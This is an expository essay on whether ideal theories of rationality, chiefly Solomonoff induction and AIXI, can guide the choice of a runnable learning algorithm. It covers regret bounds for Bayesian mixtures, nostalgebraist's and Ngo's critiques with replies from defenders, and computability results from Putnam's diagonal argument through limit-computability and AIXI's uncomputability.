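# Can an ideal theory of rationality tell a bounded agent which learning algorithm to run?

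## The ideal reasoner and the program that has to run

A learning algorithm is a program that uses data to predict what comes next or to decide what to do. Examples include fitting a straight line through past measurements and training a neural network on millions of sentences. Anyone who builds a learner has to choose one program to run on a machine with fixed memory and limited time for each answer.

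The choice matters because no program of this kind does well on every kind of data. A straight-line fit works when the data lie near a line and fails when they form a circle. According to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a basic lesson of machine learning is that every learning algorithm needs an *inductive bias*, meaning assumptions that make it succeed on some kinds of data and fail on others.

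Theories of ideal rationality describe how a reasoner with unlimited memory and time would learn. For prediction, the best-known theory is Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Its ideal reasoner weighs every computable way of predicting and does almost as well as the best of them on any data. No machine can run it, because no program can compute its predictions. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that the theory could still serve as a gold standard for learning systems. Sterkenburg, who cites the remark, doubts that builders can get any real advice from the theory. To judge who is right, we need to know exactly what the ideal is and what Solomonoff and others have proved about it.

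### Predictors, mixtures and regret

In the simplest case, bits arrive one at a time. A *predictor* is a rule that gives a probability for the next observation based on the observations so far. For example, one predictor always gives 1 a probability of 0.9, and another gives a repeat of the last bit a probability of 0.8. A predictor also assigns a probability to any finite sequence, which is the product of the probabilities it gave to each bit in turn. An assignment of probabilities to sequences is a *measure* if the empty sequence has probability 1 and the probability of each sequence equals the sum of the probabilities of its two one-bit continuations. It is a *computable measure* if a program that always halts can calculate its values to any desired accuracy. Tosses of a fair coin have a computable measure, and so do the binary digits of pi and the output of a weather simulation with some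 random noise.

The usual score for comparing predictors here is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A forecast that gave the outcome a probability of one half has a loss of one bit, and one that gave it a probability of one eighth has a loss of three. A forecast of certainty has zero loss if it was right and infinite loss if it was wrong. Information theory also calls this quantity surprise, as Bédard (2025) notes in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. Because logarithms turn products into sums, a predictor's total loss on a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. The *regret* of one predictor relative to another is its total loss minus the other's on the same sequence.

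A builder who has several predictors and cannot tell in advance which will do best can run them all and combine their forecasts in a *mixture*. The mixture starts by giving each predictor a positive *prior* weight, with the weights adding up to no more than one. Its forecast is the weighted average of the predictors' forecasts. After each observation, it multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. This is Bayes's rule, with the predictors as the hypotheses.

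The mixture's regret relative to any member has a fixed ceiling: minus the logarithm of that member's prior weight. The proof takes one line. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence x is the weighted sum of the members' probabilities,

P(x) = w(1)·P₁(x) + w(2)·P₂(x) + …,

and since no term in the sum is negative, P(x) is at least w(i)·Pᵢ(x) for each member i. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives a total loss for the mixture of at most member i's total loss plus −log w(i).

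For example, suppose three members always give "1" a probability of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. Each starts with a weight of one third, and the sequence is 1, 1, 1, 1.

| Round | Weight on the 0.9 member | Weight on the 0.5 member | Weight on the 0.1 member | Mixture's probability for "1" | Mixture's loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.713 | 0.487 |
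| 3 | 0.757 | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.799 | 0.324 |
| 4 | 0.853 | 0.146 | 0.001 | 0.841 | 0.251 |

After four rounds the mixture has lost about 2.06 bits and the best member 0.61, so the regret is 1.45 bits, below the upper bound of log₂(3) = 1.58. If the run of ones continues, the regret approaches this bound but never exceeds it. Nearly all the regret from not knowing which member to trust builds up in the first few rounds.

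The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from, so the bound holds on every sequence, including one chosen by an opponent to do damage. But it limits only the gap between the mixture and its own members. Suppose the data alternate endlessly between 1 and 0. The best member always forecasts 0.5 and loses one bit every round, and the mixture soon does about as badly. Its regret stays tiny even though its forecasts are no better than guesses. A predictor that predicted alternation would lose almost nothing, but the pool doesn't contain one. The mixture's inductive bias comes from its pool and the weights on its members.

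An obvious remedy is to enlarge the pool, which raises the bound on regret only modestly. If a member starts with a weight of one in a thousand, total regret against it over the whole future is at most about ten bits. With a starting weight of one in a million, the bound is about twenty bits.

### Solomonoff's mixture over everything computable

Solomonoff induction takes the remedy as far as it will go. Its main ingredient is a *universal Turing machine*, a program that can run any other program when fed a description of it. Imagine such a machine reading its input from a tape of fair coin flips. Most random inputs produce nothing of interest, but each particular program of length n has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of coming up. The *Solomonoff prior* gives a sequence x the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*,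 write this as a sum over programs:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum has to leave out any program that only adds bits to one already counted. The chances then add up to no more than 1, by Kraft's inequality, and Bédard gives a proof that is easy to picture. The proof assigns each program the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits start with that program. A program of length n gets an interval of width 2⁻ⁿ. If no program in the set is the beginning of another, the intervals do not overlap, so their widths cannot add up to more than 1.

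The probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits x so far, is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Sequences with short programs get high probability. A program a few dozen bits long can print a million ones in a row, whereas a typical record of a million coin tosses has no program much shorter than itself. Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more, so the probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than one. An assignment with this property is called a *semi-measure*.

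This definition amounts to a mixture of predictors, although it isn't stated as an average. Any machine T that generates data has a description q that makes the universal machine imitate T. The coin flips begin with q with probability 2^(−length of q), so M(x) is at least 2^(−length of q) times the probability that T gives to x. This is the inequality from the one-line proof, with 2^(−length of q) as the prior weight. The regret of Solomonoff's predictor relative to any computable predictor is therefore at most the number of bits needed to describe that predictor to the universal machine. If a forecaster's entire method can be described in 10,000 bits, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 10,000 bits more than that forecaster on any sequence, however long.

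If the data do come from some computable measure, whether random or concentrated on a single sequence, a stronger result holds: the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a bound on the errors for mixtures in general. It measures the distance between the mixture's forecast and the true probabilities at each step by summing, over every possible next symbol, the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities. The expected total of these distances over an infinite future is at most the natural logarithm of one over the true measure's prior weight. Because this total is finite, the distances must shrink to zero with probability one.

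For a sequence without any randomness, we can count how many times the predictor favours the wrong bit. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the total at about 1.4 mistakes for each bit in the length of a program that generates the sequence. If that program is 100 bits long, the predictor makes at most 139 mistakes in total, even though it starts out knowing nothing about the pattern. The bound does not tell us when the mistakes will occur, and Leike points out that the predictor's remaining uncertainty can shrink more slowly than any computable function.

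All these bounds depend on the choice of universal machine. A different machine assigns different lengths to the same programs, and so gives a different Solomonoff predictor. Any universal machine can simulate any other by using a translating program, so changing the machine shifts the regret bound by a constant. That constant can be arbitrarily large, and Leike concludes from this that no finite-time guarantee can hold for every choice of machine.

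*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) studies a version of the predictor whose universal computer also has an oracle, a black box that supplies information from outside. It proves that this version's regret against any rival is at most the algorithmic mutual information between that rival and the data, roughly the number of bits that the rival's description and the data have in common. So a rival can beat the ideal only to the extent that somebody built knowledge of the particular data into it beforehand. But a sensible builder does choose a learning program with built-in knowledge of the data they expect, and an advantage of a few thousand bits, though negligible over an infinite future, may be all that matters over a short one.

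AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the theory from prediction to action. It receives observations and rewards and chooses an action at every step. Its prior is a mixture of all computable environments that gives simpler ones more weight, and it takes the actions with the highest expected total reward under that mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, which is expected reward over all computable environments, again with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI's optimality is less solid than that of Solomonoff's predictor. Leike proved that a bad choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and that the measure of intelligence depends just as heavily on the prior.

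### Agent functions and agent programs

The results proved so far concern which probabilities follow which observations, but not how a machine would compute them or how long that would take. Russell and Subramanian distinguish the two in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. An *agent function* maps what an agent has observed to what it does, regardless of how the agent computes it. For a predictor, the action is to issue a forecast. An *agent program* is the code that produces an agent function on a particular machine.

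Several programs can produce the same function. A program for the three-member mixture above can store the weights and update them after every bit, as in the table. A second program could produce the same forecasts by storing only the number of ones and zeros so far and recomputing the forecast from those counts each time. One program can also produce different functions on two machines, because its answer may arrive a step late on the slower machine, and the definition counts a late action as a different action.

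Theorists have good reason to state an ideal as a function. An agent's gains and losses depend on what it does, so a standard for its behaviour applies equally to a brain and to any present or future computer. Sunehag and Hutter explicitly take this approach, deriving Solomonoff induction from four demands on outward behaviour without stipulating any inner workings. First, the agent's guess about the sequence must be a program for the reference machine. Second, its choices must stay consistent as the rewards for different guesses change, which forces it to act as though it had probabilities. Third, before any data arrive, its preference between programs may depend only on their length and on the rewards. Fourth, an observation that agrees with its chosen program must not make it switch, so long as the rewards stay the same. Together, these demands determine what the agent believes and how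 it updates, without reference to time or memory.

A builder can implement an agent function only by choosing a program that the machine can run. There may be an enormous number of these programs, but the number is finite if the machine's memory is. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function *feasible* for a machine if one of these programs produces it, with every action coming at the right moment. They stress that feasibility is a much stricter requirement than computability, which requires only that the answer come out eventually, and that far fewer functions are therefore feasible than computable.

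Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program on a personal computer under tournament rules. One can write a program that searches the game to its end and, given enough time, plays the best move. In a tournament, though, it would still be computing when it lost on time. The perfect player, whose moves would earn the most points against its opponents with the clock running, is a well-defined agent function, but they claim that no possible program produces it. They propose looking instead for the best program among those the machine can run, a standard they call bounded optimality.

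A sufficiently fast computer could in principle play perfect chess by searching the whole game tree before the clock ran out, but no program can compute Solomonoff's predictions exactly, however fast the computer. The theory can therefore help a builder choose a learning program only if it implies something about programs that all fall short of the ideal.

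## The argument that searching over all strategies gives no advice on which to run

The blogger nostalgebraist (2018) argued in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* that theories like Solomonoff induction imply nothing about the programs a builder can run. The argument began as a comment on "Embedded World-Models", a post in the series that became *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). Traditional models of rational action treat the agent as separate from its environment, but an embedded agent, like every person and robot, is part of the world it reasons about. "Embedded World-Models" called for a theory of rational belief that would give embedded agents foundations as strong as those Bayes's rule gives agents separate from their environment. In nostalgebraist's view, nobody can reasonably want such a theory, because an ideal constructed in the usual way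 has no consequences for embedded agents.

Let S be the set of all feasible strategies. An agent's observations give it some information about how well each strategy works. The theorist then defines a rule R, which is to find the best strategy in S given the observations and follow it. Most theories instead average the strategies, weighted by their performance, as Solomonoff's mixture does. R performs very well simply because it has access to every strategy in S, including the best ones. But R is usually not in S, because searching through every feasible strategy is not itself feasible. Theorists accept this because they aim only to describe ideal behaviour.

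Any program a builder can run is a single member of S. Suppose it is a good idea to average several models and to penalise complicated ones. A program that does both within its machine's limits is already in S, where R treats it as one candidate among many. R adds only the benefit of averaging and penalising on a scale that no member of S can manage, so a builder can learn nothing from R that a runnable program could use.

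A weather service might have to choose between a program that averages five small models and one that runs a single large model. Both belong to S. R would do almost as well as the better of the two, whichever that was, so R's success is no reason to prefer either.

The comment gives three instances. In Solomonoff induction, S contains every computable predictor and R is uncomputable. In logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before they are proved or refuted, S contains the strategies that run in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size), and R may take longer. The third is the Bayesian reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of every claim. A finite universe can hold a finite list of hypotheses but generally not everything that can be built from them with "and", "or" and "not". Three hundred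 yes-or-no claims have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of answers, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. This third instance fits the pattern less well, as nostalgebraist later noted.

Some readers disputed that R has to stand outside its own class. One pointed out that Solomonoff's mixture averages over all the semi-measures that a program can approach from below and is itself one of them, so it can match rivals of its own kind as well as weaker ones. Another cited reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI that can reason about agents as powerful as itself. These results were new to nostalgebraist, who welcomed them but distinguished between a theory with consequences for agents as powerful as its ideal and one with consequences for agents of arbitrarily low power. The theory of reflective AIXI can explain why reflective AIXI is well designed, but not why a real robot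 is well or badly designed, and a builder has only real robots to choose from.

### Good reasoning inside the mixture and outside it

Yudkowsky (2015), a defender of Solomonoff induction, had already raised a similar worry in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*. In the dialogue, an enthusiast called Blaine explains the theory to Ashley, a computer scientist. Blaine's strongest argument is the regret bound, which covers Ashley's own way of reasoning because some program in the mixture reasons the same way.

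Ashley objects that the good reasoning then happens inside the programs. Natural selection produced human beings, but population genetics doesn't explain how intelligence works. Similarly, a rule that promotes programs that reason well need not explain good reasoning. Blaine eventually agrees, and concedes as an example that the theory doesn't explicitly distinguish logical truths from facts that people learn by observation, a distinction he considers part of good reasoning. Ashley adds that people build explanations out of reusable parts, understand others by using their own minds as a model, and think of themselves as physical things that a glass of wine can affect. Programs in the mixture may do all of this, but the outer rule only weights and averages them.

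Blaine still thinks that the outer rule yields advice, and he lists seventeen pieces of it. Ashley asks whether each one needs the theory. One is the claim that complicated hypotheses must eventually be less probable than simple ones. Probabilities add up to one, so fewer than a hundred hypotheses can have more than one per cent each, and infinitely many complicated hypotheses must share what remains. Ashley notices that this argument works for any way of measuring complexity, so it doesn't depend on the length of a computer program.

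The particular measure of simplicity does matter in an example about galaxies. According to Blaine, people once used Occam's razor, the rule that prefers simpler explanations, to argue against the idea that certain hazy patches in the sky were distant galaxies, because the idea required so many extra stars. Solomonoff's weights depend on the length of a program and not on how much time or memory it uses. The objection therefore fails, because extra stars don't lower a hypothesis's weight if the same short laws produce them. But this lesson is about what to believe about the sky. For someone choosing a program to run, time and memory are the scarce resources, and the weights don't account for either.

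A policy that suits an ideal reasoner can even be wrong for a bounded one. In one exchange, Ashley asks whether a brain might do better by forgetting some of its data. Blaine answers that forgetting makes sense with limited computing power, but that an unlimited reasoner never expects to lose by taking in more evidence. A builder who copied the unlimited reasoner could overload the machine.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, collected reversals of this kind. His *Against strong bayesianism* (2020) argues against the view that Bayesian reasoning defines an ideal of rationality that should shape how we think about less capable reasoners, but it does not object to Bayesian statistics as a set of methods. In its fictional dialogue, Bob recommends trying to be more like an ideal Bayesian, and Alice takes him literally.

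| The ideal Bayesian | Alice's proposal | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|
| does not update on old evidence | ignore the past successes of Bayesian reasoning when judging it | that makes sense only after working out all the consequences of the evidence |
| considers every hypothesis | think about as many evil demons and simulations as possible | that wastes limited time |
| uses hypotheses that each describe a whole universe | do the same | that is far too hard for a human |
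| holds perfectly precise probabilities | calculate as many digits as possible | rough figures will do outside mathematically precise problems |
| is certain of the evidence it receives | be certain of having seen what she thinks she saw | no |
| gains nothing by predicting before the evidence arrives | stop testing hypotheses with predictions | predictions protect people from rationalising afterwards |

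Each proposal would make Alice resemble the ideal in one more respect, and Bob is right to reject them all. But his reasons come from what he knows about human limits, not from the ideal. We therefore cannot rank the ways of thinking open to Alice by how closely they resemble the ideal. Removing one departure from it while the others remain can make her reasoning worse.

Bob's remaining advice is to update on new evidence, treat degrees of belief as probabilities and start from base rates (how common something is in general). Alice replies that statisticians who reject Bayesianism care about base rates too. Ngo himself accepts most of this advice, and he credits the Bayesian perspective with clarifying what a subjective probability is. He wants each recommendation to be judged on its own merits, without support from proofs about unlimited reasoners.

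Some of Ngo's readers found Bob a weak opponent. One argued that many of Bob's answers follow naturally from the Bayesian position and only look like concessions. A fictional dialogue doesn't rule out a better defense, and Bob could have said from the start that thinking takes effort and that the best reasoner uses its effort well. That would be a good answer to Alice, but it replaces the ideal of unlimited reasoning with a standard for limited reasoners.

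### What defenders of the ideal reply

Part of the defence is that theories help people understand things as well as build them. A reader who answered nostalgebraist compared the argument to saying that engineers need aeroplanes and not fluid dynamics. The same reader also cited data compression. No program can shorten every possible file, but compression works in practice because real files have structure that most possible files lack. Someone who knows the general result understands why compression works when it does.

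Yudkowsky's Blaine compares Solomonoff's theory to Claude Shannon's work on chess. Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows from a position by necessity. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly. Nobody could run his method, but anyone who understood it would no longer share Poe's confusion. Blaine admits that Solomonoff's theory also gives no firm recipe for limited machines. The commenter, nostalgebraist, did not dispute any of this, and replied that general theories can be valuable but that theories of this type lack one practical use that people sometimes expect of them.

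The reader who defended fluid dynamics also argued that the ideal does have that use, because a builder can start from it and add assumptions until the problem becomes tractable. A depth camera, for example, records a scene as a cloud of points in space. Working out how the camera moved between two such clouds is very hard in general, but much easier if the builder assumes that the clouds differ mainly by an affine transformation, such as a shift or rotation of the whole cloud. The builder can then use iterative closest point, a method that takes little compute. It pairs each point with its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, finds the movement that best lines up the pairs, applies it, and repeats until the fit stops improving. If the system later fails, the builder knows which assumptions to check. Perhaps somebody walked through the room, and the points on their body moved differently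 from the rest.

This is a serious answer to nostalgebraist, who claimed that such an ideal cannot explain why a given program approximates it well or badly. A derivation from the ideal can explain this, since it shows where the program could go wrong. But the answer covers only programs that somebody derived in this way. Also, in the camera example, the assumption about movement narrows the choice of program more than the ideal does. Similarly, if a builder starts from Solomonoff induction and assumes that one of twenty models generates the data, the result is a mixture of twenty models that the builder had to supply, and only the program's form comes from the ideal.

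Another reader suggested that very general problems leave less choice of algorithm. A program for a narrow task can exploit the structure of that task, but a program for nearly any task has little structure to exploit and may have to resemble brute-force search. If so, the best general learner might be a bounded search over simpler strategies with a great deal of computing power, and the ideal theory would indicate its general form. nostalgebraist replied that this may well be true, but that it is a claim about which feasible algorithms work and needs its own evidence. The original argument was that it is odd to tell an agent to optimise over every procedure it could ever follow, including all the procedures for optimising.

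Limited search does exist in practice. When the argument appeared as a post, a commenter mentioned neural architecture search, in which a program looks for good neural network designs. It can in principle reach a vast number of designs but evaluates only a few. In response, nostalgebraist argued that practical lore usually comes before the ideal. Occam's razor is older than Solomonoff, and people changed their minds in the face of surprising evidence long before Bayes. To illustrate, nostalgebraist proposed a joke theory of rationality that tells people to do the most rational thing and also to drink enough water. Most rational behaviour conforms to this theory, but the part about water deserves no credit. Much of machine learning can similarly be described as Bayesian averaging over some set of models, but most of the excitement is about the models, and nobody derived neural networks from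 Bayesian first principles. The claim that practice usually comes first is historical, so a successful algorithm derived from the ideal would count against it.

The most ambitious reply is that an ideal can be useful without telling anyone what to do. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, distinguishes laws, which hold whether or not anyone can follow them, from recipes that people can carry out. Every maze that has a way through has a shortest path. A walker with a poor memory may still do best by keeping one hand on the left wall, which works if the walls connect the entrance to the exit. Suppose the maze's owner truthfully says that the next right turn is on the shortest path. The walker should turn left anyway, because breaking the rule once can leave them circling a detached block of walls for ever. The shortest path is still a fact about the maze, and a walker who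 knows it exists can infer that there is room for improvement and might look for a better method, such as writing a mapping app.

On this view, Alice was wrong to treat a law as a procedure to follow. Yudkowsky compares Bayesian updating to the Carnot cycle, which sets the theoretical limit on the efficiency of heat engines. Nobody can build a perfect Carnot engine, but the theory applies to every real heat engine, and it suggests looking for improvements where the engine loses heat.

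The comparison works less well for Solomonoff induction. An engineer can calculate the Carnot limit from two temperatures. An engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin cannot convert more than half its heat into work, so one that converts 30 per cent falls short of the limit by 20 percentage points. No program can calculate Solomonoff's loss on a set of data, so a builder cannot measure how far a predictor falls short of it. The builder can still find out which of two runnable predictors did better by comparing their log losses, without reference to the ideal. Yudkowsky anticipates the proposal to talk only about shorter paths and never about the shortest, and considers it a pointless sacrifice of a useful concept. That is fair, but a concept can inspire improvements without giving a builder a way to measure them.

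Other consequences of the Bayesian ideal are easier to apply because they constrain beliefs and involve no search. If you expect that tomorrow you will be more confident of rain than you are now, you should already be more confident. Anyone can check their beliefs for this kind of inconsistency, although the check doesn't show which belief to change.

A reader of Ngo's essay described using a similar approach to find a fault in a large company's spelling and grammar checker. The program's core combined a prior with evidence, but years of changes had obscured this, and two exponents in the formula had come to differ because unequal values seemed to fit the data best. The reader could think of no good reason for the difference, investigated, and found that some of the test data had leaked into training. Correcting the evaluation and constraining the exponents improved the checker. This is one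 person's account, but it shows a Bayesian standard helping someone find a fault in a working program. That standard was a calculation the checker could carry out in full, not a search over all strategies.

### A pool small enough to run

The regret bound also covers the earlier pool of three fixed forecasters, whose mixture a laptop can run. The advice to a builder who cannot tell which of the three will do best is to average them. This looks like a counterexample to nostalgebraist's argument, because the mixture, like R, succeeds because it has access to every member of a set, and yet the builder can use the advice.

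The argument allows for this case, however. nostalgebraist ends by saying that searching a set can have feasible implications only if something feasible lies outside the set. The pool of three meets this condition. Its members never change their forecasts, while the mixture's forecast changes as the data arrive, so the mixture is a feasible program outside the pool. If S is instead the set of everything the laptop can run, it includes the mixture.

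The theorem is still useful even though the program it describes belongs to S. S contains an enormous number of programs, and a builder needs reasons to pick one. A proof that a certain program never falls more than 1.58 bits behind any of three others is such a reason. Nostalgebraist describes every usable fact about rationality as hidden inside some member of S. This is accurate about what the members do, but it overlooks facts about how they compare, which a builder can know and act on.

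Running a mixture takes more computation than running one of its members. Suppose a machine has time for either eight small predictors or one large one. With equal weights, the mixture of eight finishes at most three bits behind the best small predictor. It cannot finish ahead, because the probability it gives the whole sequence is an average of its members' probabilities, which cannot exceed the largest of them. If the large predictor beats the best small one by 0.01 bits per observation, it will lead the mixture by at least 100 bits after 10,000 observations. If it is worse by the same margin, the mixture will lead it by at least 97. Which of these happens depends on whether the large predictor's inductive bias suits the data better than those of the small ones. The theorem does not settle this, because the large predictor is not in the pool.

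Enlarging the pool extends the guarantee to more rivals, but the mixture then takes more computation to run. If the pool holds every program the machine can run, the machine can't run the mixture. So nostalgebraist's argument shows only that the success of a search over all feasible strategies is no reason to run one of them rather than another, not that ideals of this type are useless. The same proof does give a reason to average over a small pool, but this requires no universal machine, and the builder still has to choose the pool. Solomonoff induction could offer more if a runnable program could come close to its predictions.

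## What cannot be computed, and how badly

In 1963, a year before Solomonoff published his theory, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no program could do what the theory requires. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, another philosopher, who hoped to find formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam treated such rules as a design for the cleverest possible learning machine, as Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. Such a machine would have to detect every computable pattern eventually and make computable predictions, and Putnam proved that no machine can do both.

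### Putnam's diagonal argument

A predictor *converges* on a deterministic sequence if the probability it gives to the correct next bit approaches 1. In its modern form, Putnam's theorem is that no computable predictor converges on every computable sequence.

To prove this, we can take any computable predictor and build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we run the predictor on the bits so far and append a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. One always exists, because the two probabilities add up to 1. The resulting sequence is computable, since a program can generate it by using the predictor as a subroutine. But the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so it doesn't converge. Its log loss is at least one bit at every step, whereas a program that generates the sequence could predict it without any loss.

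Laplace's rule of succession is a convenient example of a predictor that the construction defeats. After n bits, k of them ones, the rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1. If we resolve ties by choosing 1, the construction is as follows.

| Step | Bits so far | Rule's probability for 1 | Bit we add | Rule's loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 1 | 1.000 |
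| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.585 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 | 1.322 |

The rule has lost about 4.9 bits after four steps and about 103 after a hundred, slightly more than if it had forecast 0.5 every time. But the sequence alternates, so a program that forecasts 1 at the start and then the opposite of the previous bit loses nothing.

Mixing Laplace's rule with a predictor of alternation could repair this failure. But the mixture is also computable, so the same construction yields a different sequence that defeats it. The construction also works if the predictor delivers its probabilities only as ever closer approximations. A program cannot always recognise an exact tie from approximations, but it can always find an outcome with a probability below 0.51, which gives the predictor a loss of at least 0.97 bits.

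Carnap responded by considering only laws on which the chance of a symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam had argued that existing scientific methods could confirm, for example, a law that singles out the prime-numbered positions in a sequence, but Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. Carnap's restriction is an inductive bias whether or not he was right about physicists, and the theorem implies that every computable learner has an inductive bias.

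Putnam thought the trouble lay in Carnap's kind of rule, and he proposed an alternative. Scientists suggest hypotheses over time, and the method predicts with the earliest one that still fits the data. If anyone ever suggests the true hypothesis, the method will settle on it. Sterkenburg, building on earlier work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, shows that this comparison is flawed. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so Putnam's method meets his first condition only with outside help, and a Bayesian with the same help could do equally well by averaging the hypotheses on the list. A builder can complete either method so that it detects any particular computable pattern, but no completed program detects them all. Neither method specifies which hypotheses the builder should include.

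### Approximation from below

No program can list exactly the programs that take a number and always halt with a number. Suppose one could. We could then write a new program that takes a number k, runs the kth program on the list on input k, and adds one to the result. The new program always halts, but it differs from the first program on the list when the input is 1, from the second when the input is 2, and so on, so it is missing from the list. This is called a diagonal argument because, if we write the outputs in a grid with a row for each program and a column for each input, the new program adds one to each entry on the diagonal.

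A program *can* list all programs if the list may include those that never halt. The trick of adding one to the kth program's output on input k then fails, because that program may run forever and never produce an output. Solomonoff's theory, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, uses such a list. It includes every machine that turns random bits into output, even those that stall after printing a few symbols. These machines generate the semi-measures described earlier, whose probabilities for the next bit may add up to less than one.

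A program can approximate any of these semi-measures from below, producing estimates that never decrease and that converge to the true value. For Solomonoff's prior M, it runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−length) for each one that prints the sequence x. Once programs of 5 and 8 bits have printed x, M(x) must be at least 0.035. The estimate may rise as other programs print x, but it never exceeds M(x).

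Solomonoff's mixture belongs to the class it averages, so it seems to meet both of Putnam's conditions if we accept approximation from below in place of computability.

But a forecaster needs the probability of the next bit given the bits so far, which is the ratio M(x followed by 1)/M(x). Both parts of the ratio rise as the computation goes on, so the ratio can move either way. Suppose the current estimates are 0.03 for x followed by 1 and 0.04 for x, which makes the forecast 0.75. If the search then finds a 5-bit program that prints x followed by 0, the forecast drops to 0.42. Another 5-bit program that prints x followed by 1 would raise it to 0.60.

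Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that no program can approximate these forecasts from below. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof by contradiction. If such a program existed, we could use it to build a sequence that starts with ones. The program would check longer and longer runs of ones in parallel until it confirmed that the predictor gives the next 1 a probability above one half. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of ones is a computable sequence and Solomonoff's predictor converges on it. We would then add a 0, continue with ones until the program confirmed the same thing again, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence is computable and contains infinitely many zeros, but the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half before each of them, which contradicts its convergence on every computable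 sequence.

The forecasts are only *limit-computable*, which means a program can produce estimates that converge to the right answer, but the estimates may move up or down and we can't tell how close they are. Sterkenburg's construction doesn't work on these forecasts because we can never confirm from the estimates that a probability is above one half.

Counting every limit-computable predictor as a possible method would not let us find a best one among them. The limit-computable functions are exactly those that a program can compute with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary black box that reports whether any given program halts. Putnam's proof also works for programs that consult this oracle, so no limit-computable predictor converges on every limit-computable sequence. An oracle that also covers programs using the first one leads to the next level of what logicians call the *arithmetical hierarchy*.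 Sterkenburg points out that the two proofs together block the search for a universal predictor at every level.

### Forecasts with a deadline

Leike and Hutter (2015) nevertheless argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that limit-computability is the right requirement for an ideal. A limit-computable function has an *anytime algorithm*, a program whose guesses converge to the function's value and which a user can stop at any time to get a provisional answer. Functions higher up the hierarchy have no such algorithm. Leike and Hutter conclude that a model that is not limit-computable would be "useless to guide practical research".

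A user has to decide when to stop the approximation. Suppose a weather service must publish its forecast at six o'clock. It could run the approximation for exactly one hour, or until the estimate has moved by less than 0.01 over the last billion steps. If a program can carry out the stopping rule and the rule always stops, the approximation and the rule together form a computable predictor. Putnam's construction then yields a computable sequence on which this predictor never does better than a coin flip. Sterkenburg presents this as a dilemma, because the weather service cannot use a stopping rule that no program can carry out.

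For every computable schedule of waiting times, there are data on which the estimate is still badly wrong when time runs out. The forecasts are not computable, but they would be if a program could work out how long to wait for a forecast accurate to any given margin.

A predictor that doesn't always have to answer can use a method that Karlis Podnieks published in 1975 and Belot describes in *Mechanical Turkeys*. After n bits, the method takes roughly the first log₂(n) programs from a list of all programs and runs them in parallel until one reproduces the data and supplies another bit, which it uses as its guess. If none does, it never answers. A wrong guess eliminates the program responsible, so the method can make only about twenty wrong guesses in the first million bits. If the program that generates the sequence is number N on the list, the method always answers once it has seen 2ᴺ bits.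 Its error rate therefore falls to zero on every computable sequence.

But the method searches forever if none of the programs it is running fits the data. Even on a computable sequence it may give no answer for a very long time, since 2ᴺ is about 10³⁰ when N is 100. No method that always answers can match this method's error rate on every computable sequence, because we can build a computable sequence on which all of that method's guesses are wrong.

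Limit-computability is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement for an ideal, but it isn't enough to make the ideal usable. It distinguishes ideals that more computing time would eventually bring closer from those that would stay out of reach however long the computation ran. But someone who has to act after a given amount of time can't use it to judge how good the answer is.

### Where AIXI falls

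AIXI, which extends Solomonoff's theory to action, is also uncomputable. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. If AIXI's choices were computable, there would also be a computable environment that gives no reward as long as the agent makes those choices, and the maximum reward forever after it first departs from them. AIXI would assign this environment a positive prior weight, w. As the agent followed its policy and received no reward, the value it expected from continuing would fall below w. But departing would always have an expected value of at least w, so AIXI's choices would not be optimal, which contradicts its definition.

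Two difficulties also push AIXI further up the hierarchy. One is that no finite calculation can establish that two actions have exactly the same expected value, even though either will do when they are tied. Accepting any policy whose expected value is within a small margin of the best avoids this problem. Leike and Hutter show that this margin can shrink towards zero over time, so little expected value is lost.

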